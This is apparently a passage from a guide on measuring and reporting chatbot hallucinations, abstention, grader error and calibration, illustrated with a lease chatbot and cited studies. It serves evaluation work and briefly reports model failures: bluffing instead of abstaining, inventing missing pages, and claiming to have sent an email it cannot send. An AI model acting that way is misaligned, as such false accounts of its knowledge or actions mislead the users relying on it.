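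The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate were 0.6%, the chance of 500 correct answers in a row would be 0.994^500, or about 5%, so 500 prompts with no errors are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the same limit, as well as the 300,000 items that Pieces Technologies would have needed to support its claim.

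Figures for a single subject are much less certain. If 50 of the 500 prompts were about leases and the chatbot got 5 of them wrong, the rate would again be 10%, but the 95% range would run from about 4% to 21%. This range uses the Wilson method, which suits small samples better than the formula above. A developer who wants to advertise the product to tenants should collect more lease questions.

Detecting a small difference between models also takes a large sample. Without search, OpenAI found errors in 12.0% of answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking and 12.7% from GPT-5.1 Thinking. If each model were tested on a separate random sample of 2,000 prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 points, far more than the 0.7-point difference itself. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin, but the developer then has to calculate it from the paired results.

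Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Asking 50 questions ten times each produces 500 answers and shows how much the model's answers vary, but it covers only 50 questions. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI calculates ranges for some capability tests by resampling repeated attempts at the same problems, and warns that these ranges can be too narrow for small datasets, especially when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%.

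### Errors by the grader

None of these margins accounts for grading errors. Another model usually grades large tests, because people are slow and expensive, and developers publish little about how accurate these graders are. OpenAI acknowledges that the models used to find errors in GPT-5.2's answers may make errors themselves. The card's section on hallucinations describes the grader, which has web access, but the text gives no error rate.

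Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports grader errors in two safety tests. In a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the grader wrongly marked some of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers as failures. Some answers were also wrongly marked as failures in a test with images related to self-harm, where staff found the errors by checking the answers by hand.

Graders may also favour answers from their own model family. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models in some tests to reduce this bias, but a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades AA-Omniscience. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that researchers routinely treat a grader's raw scores as estimates of quality, without correcting them or giving a margin of error.

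When errors are rare, even a good grader can greatly overstate the error rate. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong, a true error rate of 2%. The grader catches 90% of the wrong answers, so it flags 18. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 980 good answers, or about 29. The measured error rate is then 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and most of the 47 flagged answers are good.

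A formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, reverses the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for model graders. In terms of error rates it is

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, that is (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), which gives 2%.

The developer has to estimate the catch rate and the false-flag rate from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the LLM judge have marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a margin of error for the corrected rate and a method for choosing the calibration set to reduce that margin.

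The margin of error can still be wide. If people check 200 good answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged 6, the false-flag rate is 3%, plus or minus about 2.4 points. That margin is larger than the 2% error rate the developer is trying to measure.

Calibration also has to match the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that sharing one calibration between models can bias the comparison, and that the problem grows as the grader gets weaker. Suppose a new chatbot also has a true error rate of 2%, but writes more clearly, so the grader wrongly flags only 2% of its good answers. The test reports an error rate of 3.8%. If the developer corrects this with the old chatbot's false-flag rate of 3%, the result is 0.9%, and the new chatbot appears to make fewer than half as many errors as the old one.

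For a product with few errors, it is often simpler to have people recheck every answer the grader flags. In the example, they would read 47 answers, clear the 29 good ones and confirm 18 errors. The other two errors are among the unflagged answers, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of those. The developer can then report 1.8% as confirmed errors, and state how many unflagged answers the reviewers read and what they found.

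## Reporting how often a model abstains, and how well

Two models with almost the same accuracy can give very different numbers of wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

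Both models are now old, but they make good examples because OpenAI published all three shares. A reliability note should report the same three: correct, wrong and abstained. They add up to 100%, and a reader can calculate every common error rate from them. A single "hallucination rate" isn't enough for this, because a model that gets 26% of questions wrong could have answered the other 74% correctly or abstained on all of them.

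### Four measures from the same answers

In these formulas, C, W and A are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and N is the number of questions. P is the number of partly correct answers, which is zero in OpenAI's comparison.

| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | W / N | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate among attempts | W / (C + P + W) | 54% | 76% |
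| AA hallucination rate | W / (P + W + A) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / N | −4 | −51 |

In its post, OpenAI calls the first measure the "rate of hallucinations", while Artificial Analysis calls the third the "hallucination rate". A developer could therefore advertise gpt-5-thinking-mini's hallucination rate as 26% or 33%, and a critic could reply that 54% of its answers were wrong.

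Before the tenant asks a question, she can use the wrong-answer share to judge how likely she is to get a wrong answer. Once she has an answer, the error rate among attempts is more relevant. gpt-5-thinking-mini did poorly on that measure, since it was wrong more often than right when it answered. It gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini mainly because it abstained so often.

The AA hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or getting part of the answer. This is a good measure of bluffing, but it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its next version answers 20 of those 30 correctly and is otherwise the same. The AA hallucination rate goes up from 40% to 67%, because the same 20 wrong answers are now divided by 30 questions instead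 of 50.

### Why grading on accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, explains why models guess so much. It starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

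Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests discourage this. A test that counts only right answers gives zero for both "I don't know" and a mistake. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may choose the version that guesses more.

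Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a mistake costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% therefore requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, apparently by mistake.)

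The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 25 | 10 | 40 | −10 |
| Model B | 40 | 5 | 55 | 35 | 25 |

The two models tie at a penalty of 1.25, which corresponds to a threshold of about 56%. Someone using the chatbot for a pub quiz would prefer model A. The tenant would be better off with model B, because she could owe months of rent if she relies on the wrong notice period. If the developer publishes the three shares, each user can apply their own penalty, whereas a net score alone fixes the penalty at 1 for both users.

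Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested their remedy in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, giving the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers conflict.

With no scoring rule in the prompt, this safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers from 71% to 61%. Its net score rose from 43 to 52, so its wrong answers must have fallen from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed about two thirds of the errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain did not come from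 abstention.

### Objections to the penalty

Real users almost never state a confidence threshold. The tenant won't write "answer only if you are 75% sure", and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. The main figures in a note should therefore come from tests that use the product's normal instructions. A test with stated penalties is still useful to a company that writes its own instructions, because it shows whether the model abstains more when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher.

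Any particular penalty is also somewhat arbitrary. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake causes, which depends on the user and the task. But they argue that stating the threshold makes the grading fair even if somebody picked the number at random, just as students can accept an exam's marking scheme without agreeing with it. This is a good defence of a benchmark, but it doesn't help the reader of a note, who still has to decide how bad a wrong answer would be.

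More seriously, a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but not a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, with threshold-based rewards and could not establish consistent gains. Each training run used only 504 questions, so a larger effort might succeed. They had better results from a separate program that decided which of the model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, the program released answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. On a second set, it scored worse than a system that always abstains.

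OpenAI argues that a model needs much less computation to judge its confidence than to be accurate. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. The example is convincing for that case, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has learned some Māori has a harder task, because it has to estimate how reliable its Māori is. Most questions about leases probably involve this harder task.

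It is also unclear how much hallucination test grading causes. The survey of benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to prefer models that guess, but not how often they act on it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. There is better evidence that accuracy scores mislead readers. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, which normally abstains often, became more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt stated how they would score the answers, so the older model's lead had come from its readiness to guess.

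### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis. An automated system writes questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes ambiguous ones. The first version covered 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date.

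The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The results therefore describe a model that has been warned against wrong answers, and a product without that warning may abstain less often.

The grader marks each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* gives the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, where the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct because it lacks the required precision, while "28.0" is wrong. If the model says it isn't certain without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted. Partly correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the net score.

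For version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis's page has a different model at the top of each of its three rankings:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh effort), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| AA hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

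The shares behind these figures are more informative than the rankings. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right. The same performance can therefore be reported as wrong answers on 22% of questions or as a hallucination rate of 69%, and a buyer who saw only the second figure might dismiss the most accurate model in the test.

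For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score and the AA hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three on net score, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. A housing charity that can look up unanswered questions elsewhere might still choose Argon.

Figures from secondary sources need checking. In the news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) attributes the 4.2% figure to the Artificial Analysis test. Artificial Analysis's page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so Voss may have confused the two Google models. A reliability note should use the figure from Artificial Analysis.

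A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0. *AA-Omniscience* notes that in 2025 this would have ranked fourth out of 36 models. The best score then was 4.8. The leading models now score far above zero, but many products use cheaper models, so a buyer should check whether a model with a score near zero gives about as many wrong answers as right ones or hardly answers at all.

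Kalai and colleagues also caution that the net score rewards a guess whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. They consider this better than rewarding every guess, but not suitable for every use.

### When a model abstains too often

A developer can easily reduce wrong answers by telling the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried this on a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Without the instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With it, the model got only 22% of its answers wrong, but it answered only 29% of the questions. Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, almost stopped answering, attempting 0.2% of the questions.

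To find out whether the abstentions were justified, Zong and colleagues asked the model for its best guess after each one. They could then measure the share of would-be errors that the model avoided by abstaining and the share of would-be correct answers that it still gave. GPT-5 mini avoided 88% of its errors but gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right.

A lease chatbot's developer could run the same test. Suppose the chatbot gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. When the developer asks for a best guess on those 40, it gets 10 right and 30 wrong. By abstaining, the chatbot avoided 30 of 40 possible errors (75%) and still gave 50 of 60 possible correct answers (83%). Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives 58. Zong and colleagues use this measure, written as 0.58, to summarise how well a model abstains on questions it would get wrong while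 answering those it would get right. A model that abstained at random would score about zero, however often it abstained.

A correct guess after an abstention doesn't prove that the model should have answered. If a model abstains whenever its chance of being right is 40%, then 40% of its guesses on those questions will be right, but a user would still be wise not to act on them. In Zong and colleagues' test, about 36% of GPT-5 mini's guesses after abstaining were right, according to their figures for coverage and errors. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right, so those abstentions were justified on average.

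Whether a model abstains too much therefore depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Zong and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, which includes a request for a confidence score, the points for right answers and abstentions, and principles such as telling the truth. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, compared with 29% under the simple instruction. It answered 36.4% of all questions correctly and 20.0% incorrectly, up from 22.6% and 6.4%. At a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, both prompts have a net score of about 16. At a penalty of 3, the simple instruction would score 3 and the longer prompt −24.

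A reduction in errors can also look better than it is if the developer doesn't report how many correct answers were lost. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a method in which the model lists the information a question requires, scores its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average score is at least 0.90. Across eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, a reduction of about a third. But correct answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 79%, and Şenol classes 69% of the abstentions as "lost value". The method lost roughly two correct answers for each error it prevented, so it is worth using only where a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

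### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Some products show a confidence score with an answer. The score helps the tenant only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

To test this, a developer groups the answers by stated confidence and compares that confidence with each group's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers at 90% confidence, of which 150 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 60 are right. The first group is 75% accurate, a gap of 15 points, and the second has no gap. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group, which here is 10 points. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for its confidence, the error on the answers it was willing to give was about 20 points, and their longer prompt reduced it to about 15.

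Good calibration is not enough by itself. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the tenant can't use the number to decide which answers to check. The Brier score also reflects how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, and a right one adds only 0.01. Terven and colleagues caution that a better score can come from better calibration or from better separation, so a note should also show the accuracy at each level of confidence.

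Calibration can also fail when the questions change. Terven and colleagues adjusted their confidence scores using one set of trivia questions, then applied the same adjustment to a second set. On that second set, their program for deciding which answers to release did worse than always abstaining. A developer who calibrates a chatbot on general knowledge should test the calibration again on questions about leases before showing tenants a confidence percentage.

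Many products state no confidence, but a developer can still check whether they abstain at the right times. The developer states a confidence threshold in the prompt and checks whether the model's answers are right at least that often. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". In their 2026 experiment, all four models answered too readily even when told the penalty for a mistake, and had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, although the prompt had made answering worthwhile only above that level. All four models date from 2025, so their successors need a fresh test.

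### Scoring hedged answers

A hedged reply such as "I think it's two months, but check the clause" falls between a confident answer and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't cover such replies, so a developer has to decide how to score them before grading begins.

Counting hedged mistakes as abstentions would be a poor choice, because a developer could then lower its error rate by adding "please check this" to every reply. The opposite rule, which ignores the hedge, is hard on a model that gave a fair warning. A sensible compromise is to grade the answer that the user would act on and record the warning separately. If the lease requires three months' notice, the grades would be:

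| Reply | Grade | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| "Two months." | Wrong | No warning |
| "I think it's two months, but check the clause." | Wrong | Warning |
| "I'm 60% sure it's three months." | Correct | Confidence of 60% |
| "Somewhere between two and four months." | Partly correct | Range given |
| "I can't tell from this lease." | Abstained | Best guess, if the developer asks for one |

The developer can then compare the error rates of answers with and without a warning. If 30% of answers with a warning are wrong, but only 6% of those without one are, the warning is useful to the tenant. If both error rates are 10%, she can ignore the warning.

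Long answers are harder because a model may be able to get some of the facts right but not others. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask for a short description of a person or thing that includes three specific facts, and give one point for each. An abstention also earns one point, so answering scores better than abstaining only if the model would get more than one of the three facts right on average. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, that is a threshold of about 33%, which is low for legal or medical questions.

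Robertson and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if the model refuses, deflects the question or admits that it doesn't recognise the subject. A reliability note should count refusals separately, for the reasons given earlier. Their automatic step for classifying replies as relevant, hallucinated or abstained agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the step that checks individual facts. A developer's human checks of the grader should therefore include a sample of the replies it marked as abstentions.

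### What the note should contain

The entries below are for an imaginary lease chatbot tested on 1,000 real questions, all with answers. Questions without an answer need a separate table, because abstaining may be the right response to them.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction on abstaining | The product's normal instructions, which tell it to say when it is unsure |
| Correct | 700 (70%) |
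| Partly correct | 40 (4%) |
| Wrong | 80 (8%, plus or minus 1.7 points) |
| Abstained for lack of knowledge | 160 (16%) |
| Refused on safety grounds | 20 (2%) |
| Error rate among attempts | 9.8%, which is 80 wrong answers out of 820 attempts |
| Score at stated penalties | 62 at a penalty of 1; 46 at a penalty of 3 |
| Best guesses after abstaining | 48 of 160 right |
| Rule for hedged answers | Graded on the answer given, with warnings counted separately |
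| Answers with a warning | 120, of which 36 were wrong (30%) |
| Answers without a warning | 700, of which 44 were wrong (6%) |
| Stated confidence | The product shows none; if it did, accuracy at each level |
| Any other published rate | Its name, formula and the numbers used |

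## Reporting what a model does when facts are missing

A chatbot can score well on questions that have answers and still invent the contents of a page it was never given. Developers therefore also need to test it on questions that deliberately leave out necessary information, and to use a scoring rule that treats a definite answer to these questions as probably wrong.

### Six kinds of missing fact

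The tenant could run into all six of these in one afternoon.

| What is missing | Example prompt | Right response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true premise | "Which clause lets me leave without notice?" | No clause does; the break clause on page 9 requires three months' notice | Picks a clause and misreads it to fit the question |
| The thing itself, which does not exist | "What does 'reversion nullius' mean in a lease?" | It knows of no such term; "reversion" alone is the landlord's right to the property when the lease ends | Supplies a definition and a Latin origin |
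| A detail of the question | "How much notice do I have to give?", with no lease and no country | Asks where she lives and what kind of tenancy she has | Gives one country's rule as if it applied everywhere |
| A file or page | "What does page 9 say about leaving early?", with eight pages uploaded | The file ends at page 8; asks for page 9 | Invents a clause |
| A tool | "Email my landlord that I'm leaving", in a product that cannot send email | It can't send email; offers a draft for her to send | Reports that it has sent the email |
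| A change since training | "What is the largest deposit a landlord can ask for?", after the legal limit has changed | Looks up the current limit, or gives the old one with its date and an official place to check | Gives the old limit as current |

These kinds of prompts overlap. If the lease ended at page 8, the prompt about page 9 would have a false premise, and asking for the page would send the tenant looking for something that doesn't exist. Before the test, the developer should decide which kind each prompt belongs to and which replies will pass.

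### What reasoning training does to abstention

Abstention results for one kind of question are a poor guide to results for another. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 language models more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. The questions involved false premises, outdated facts, missing context, unclear requests, matters of opinion and problems with no known answer. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained, including by pointing out the problem with the question. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

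Larger models were hardly better. Average recall was almost the same for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as for the version with 405 billion.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from, so the main difference within each pair was the extra training. Recall was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. For some maths and science questions, the researchers had deleted everything before the final question. A faulty file reader could cause a similar problem by dropping a page of figures. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Their intermediate steps expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite.

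Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models fail to abstain because of the reward used in training. If a model is rewarded only for correct final answers, and every training problem has one, nothing in training teaches it that some problems don't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports part of this account, finding that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain in their answers. If so, developers may be able to improve the final answer without first teaching the model to recognise that facts are missing.

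The 24% comes from two pairs of models that are now old, and a buyer shouldn't apply it to a current product. The grader, a small Llama model, also agreed with human markers only 88% of the time. But the comparison is a good reason to rerun these tests whenever a developer adds reasoning to a product or raises the reasoning effort. The product may become more accurate but worse at noticing a missing page.

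A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, with few more needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but their doubt matters less in a note about the finished product.

Developers should report needless abstentions separately. Suppose a developer tests a lease chatbot on 100 complete leases and 100 with a page removed. The chatbot detects 84 of the missing pages and wrongly reports a gap in 4 of the complete leases, so 84 of its 88 warnings, or 95%, are right. If only one upload in twenty is incomplete in real use, then out of 1,000 uploads the chatbot would detect 42 of the 50 missing pages but give 38 false alarms, and only 53% of its warnings would be right. The note should therefore give both the share of gaps detected and the share of complete files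 that trigger a false alarm, since neither depends on how common incomplete files are.

### Things that do not exist

Invented terms make convenient test questions because any confident description of one is wrong, so the developer needs no answer key. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 plausible names and terms, such as "reversion nullius", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those with no match in a collection of text of more than 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A few may still be real, since the collection dates from 2023 and is incomplete.

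The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models treated an invented concept as real. Six widely used open models did so in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the concept existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a smaller set of invented terms, the figures were 2.8% and 35.0%. A tenant who finds an odd phrase in her landlord's letter will ask what it means, so a developer who tests only "Does this term exist?" will underestimate the error rate that users encounter.

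Specialised training did not reliably help. SaulLM, a legal model, described invented legal terms as real in 89.7% of replies, compared with 63.8% for the general model it came from. One medical model did better than its general version, and another did worse.

Invented terms are a reasonable stand-in for the rare real terms that many tenants will ask about. Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented, rare and common concepts across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset. Abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare real ones, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, which is another reason to publish false alarms.

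A reply that abstains can still contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from different models and found that 23 also made specific claims about related things. Of these, 11 contained false or invented information, which is 17.2% of the 64. With so few replies, the 95% range runs from about 10% to 28%. A chatbot might correctly tell the tenant that it doesn't recognise "reversion nullius", then suggest that she may be thinking of another doctrine that also doesn't exist. A grader who stops reading at "I don't recognise this term" would pass that reply.

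Jung and Gonen's results on reasoning only partly match those of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose AbstentionBench found that more reasoning generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse. In Jung and Gonen's tests, newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, usually denied that an invented term existed when asked directly, but had high failure rates on the other prompts. However, gpt-oss-20b did better at medium reasoning effort than at low. Jung and Gonen did not compare each reasoning model with its ordinary version, and they counted only replies that reached a final answer, which gpt-oss-20b often failed to do at higher effort. Their results therefore do not settle whether current reasoning models still have this weakness in abstention.

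Web search often helps because a search for an invented term returns no results, which the model treats as a sign that the term may not exist. Jung and Gonen expect less benefit for rare terms with a few matches, for languages with less material online, and for products whose privacy requirements rule out search.

### Files and tools the model never had

Anthropic publishes separate results for missing files and missing tools, which it groups under "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that these are cases where the model misrepresents its own context, for example by claiming a tool it doesn't have or inventing content from a missing input. The test uses two sets of 500 prompts. Anthropic's scores for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 give the share of replies without the fault:

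| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt requests an unavailable tool | 84.8% | 89.5% |
| Prompt refers to missing context | 93.8% | 91.8% |

Opus 4.7 did better when tools were missing, and Mythos Preview when context was missing. An average of the two tests would hide this from a buyer, putting the models at 89.3% and 90.7%. The difference on missing context may be due to chance. If Anthropic had tested each model on a separate sample of 500 prompts, the margin of error on a two-point difference would be about 3 points.

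Opus 4.7 failed on 8.2% of the prompts that referred to missing context. Such failures should be rarer in ordinary use, where most prompts don't refer to anything missing. If 2% of a product's requests referred to missing context, and the model failed on them as often as in the test, it would invent the missing context in about one request in 600. A reliability note should give the failure rate for incomplete requests and, if the developer can estimate it, the share of requests that are incomplete.

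Anthropic reports separately on how its models handle false premises. Mythos Preview was honest about them in 80.0% of replies, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was harder than the version used in earlier cards. A chart in the card labelled these figures a "dishonesty rate", apparently by mistake, and a reader who took the label literally would have ranked the models in reverse. A plain sentence such as "the model accepted a false premise in 20% of tests" is harder to misread.

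Press coverage can make these measures even harder to tell apart. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives one honesty rate in its title but describes four kinds of test. One tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, which has little to do with how it handles missing facts.

A developer who runs similar tests has to make sure that the model could have detected the gap. Suppose a lease is missing page 9 and the file reader strips out page numbers. The model receives continuous text with no sign that a page is missing. If it then answers that the lease contains no break clause, the remedy is to add a page count to the file reader. The test should include files with and without page numbers, and the developer should report the results for each group separately.

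The instructions must also allow a useful reply, as OpenAI's test with missing chart images showed. For example, a lease tool that may reply only with a number of months cannot report a missing page. A tool the model relies on can also fail during use, as in OpenAI's test with a broken search tool, so a developer should test the model both without the tool and with the tool returning an error.

### Outdated answers and answers that change

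One round of questions isn't enough to test a model on facts that change. For its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

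Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated facts as current. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, but it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. TRT Haber reports that Gemini and Claude presented the old figure outright in some of their answers.

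Other answers changed from day to day although the facts had not. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. A user who asked only once could not have known whether the answer was correct.

Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. If the reply had shown the two figures and their dates, a careful reader could have caught the error.

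Full Fact also found that chatbots gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. The questions were under-specified, and so is the tenant's question about notice if she doesn't say whether she lives in England or Scotland.

The study covers only 22 questions, mostly on British public life, so it is a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in general. Its strength is the daily repetition. A chatbot that gets the same 2 questions out of 20 wrong every day has the same 10% error rate as one that gets every question wrong on one day in ten. Asking again the next day will usually expose the second chatbot's mistakes but never the first one's. A developer who repeats a test should publish how many questions received conflicting answers, alongside the overall error rate.

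Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the real problem is the chatbots' tone, according to TRT Haber. They sounded equally confident whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. This matters because, according to Open Data Institute research covered in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, users tend to overlook signs of error or trust automated systems above their own judgement, and so follow bad advice.

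### Why a cutoff date is not enough

Many developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. The tenant can't use this date to decide whether to trust the model's answer about the deposit limit unless she knows when the limit last changed, and if she knew that, she would probably know the limit too.

A model can also give outdated answers about facts that changed before its cutoff. The training data for a model with a January 2026 cutoff could include about seven months of pages with the new asylum rate, but also all the pages written while £8.86 was correct. Nobody corrects most of those older pages. A change shortly before the cutoff is likely to appear in few documents, and Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts suggests that a model will often get such a change wrong.

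Search makes a model's knowledge cutoff even less clear. In September 2026, a journalist tried five questions on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*. All three correctly named the winner of that summer's World Cup. Claude had information about the new Siri in iOS 27, Apple's latest phone software, but even with search on, it named the iPhone 17 series as the newest iPhones after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. No single date could separate the facts Claude had from the ones it was missing. The trial was small and informal, and the article identifies the Claude model as version 4.6, which was no longer Anthropic's newest.

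A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at abstaining when its information is out of date. For one AbstentionBench dataset, Kirichenko and colleagues used questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. Models with higher accuracy on the dataset tended to abstain less on those questions.

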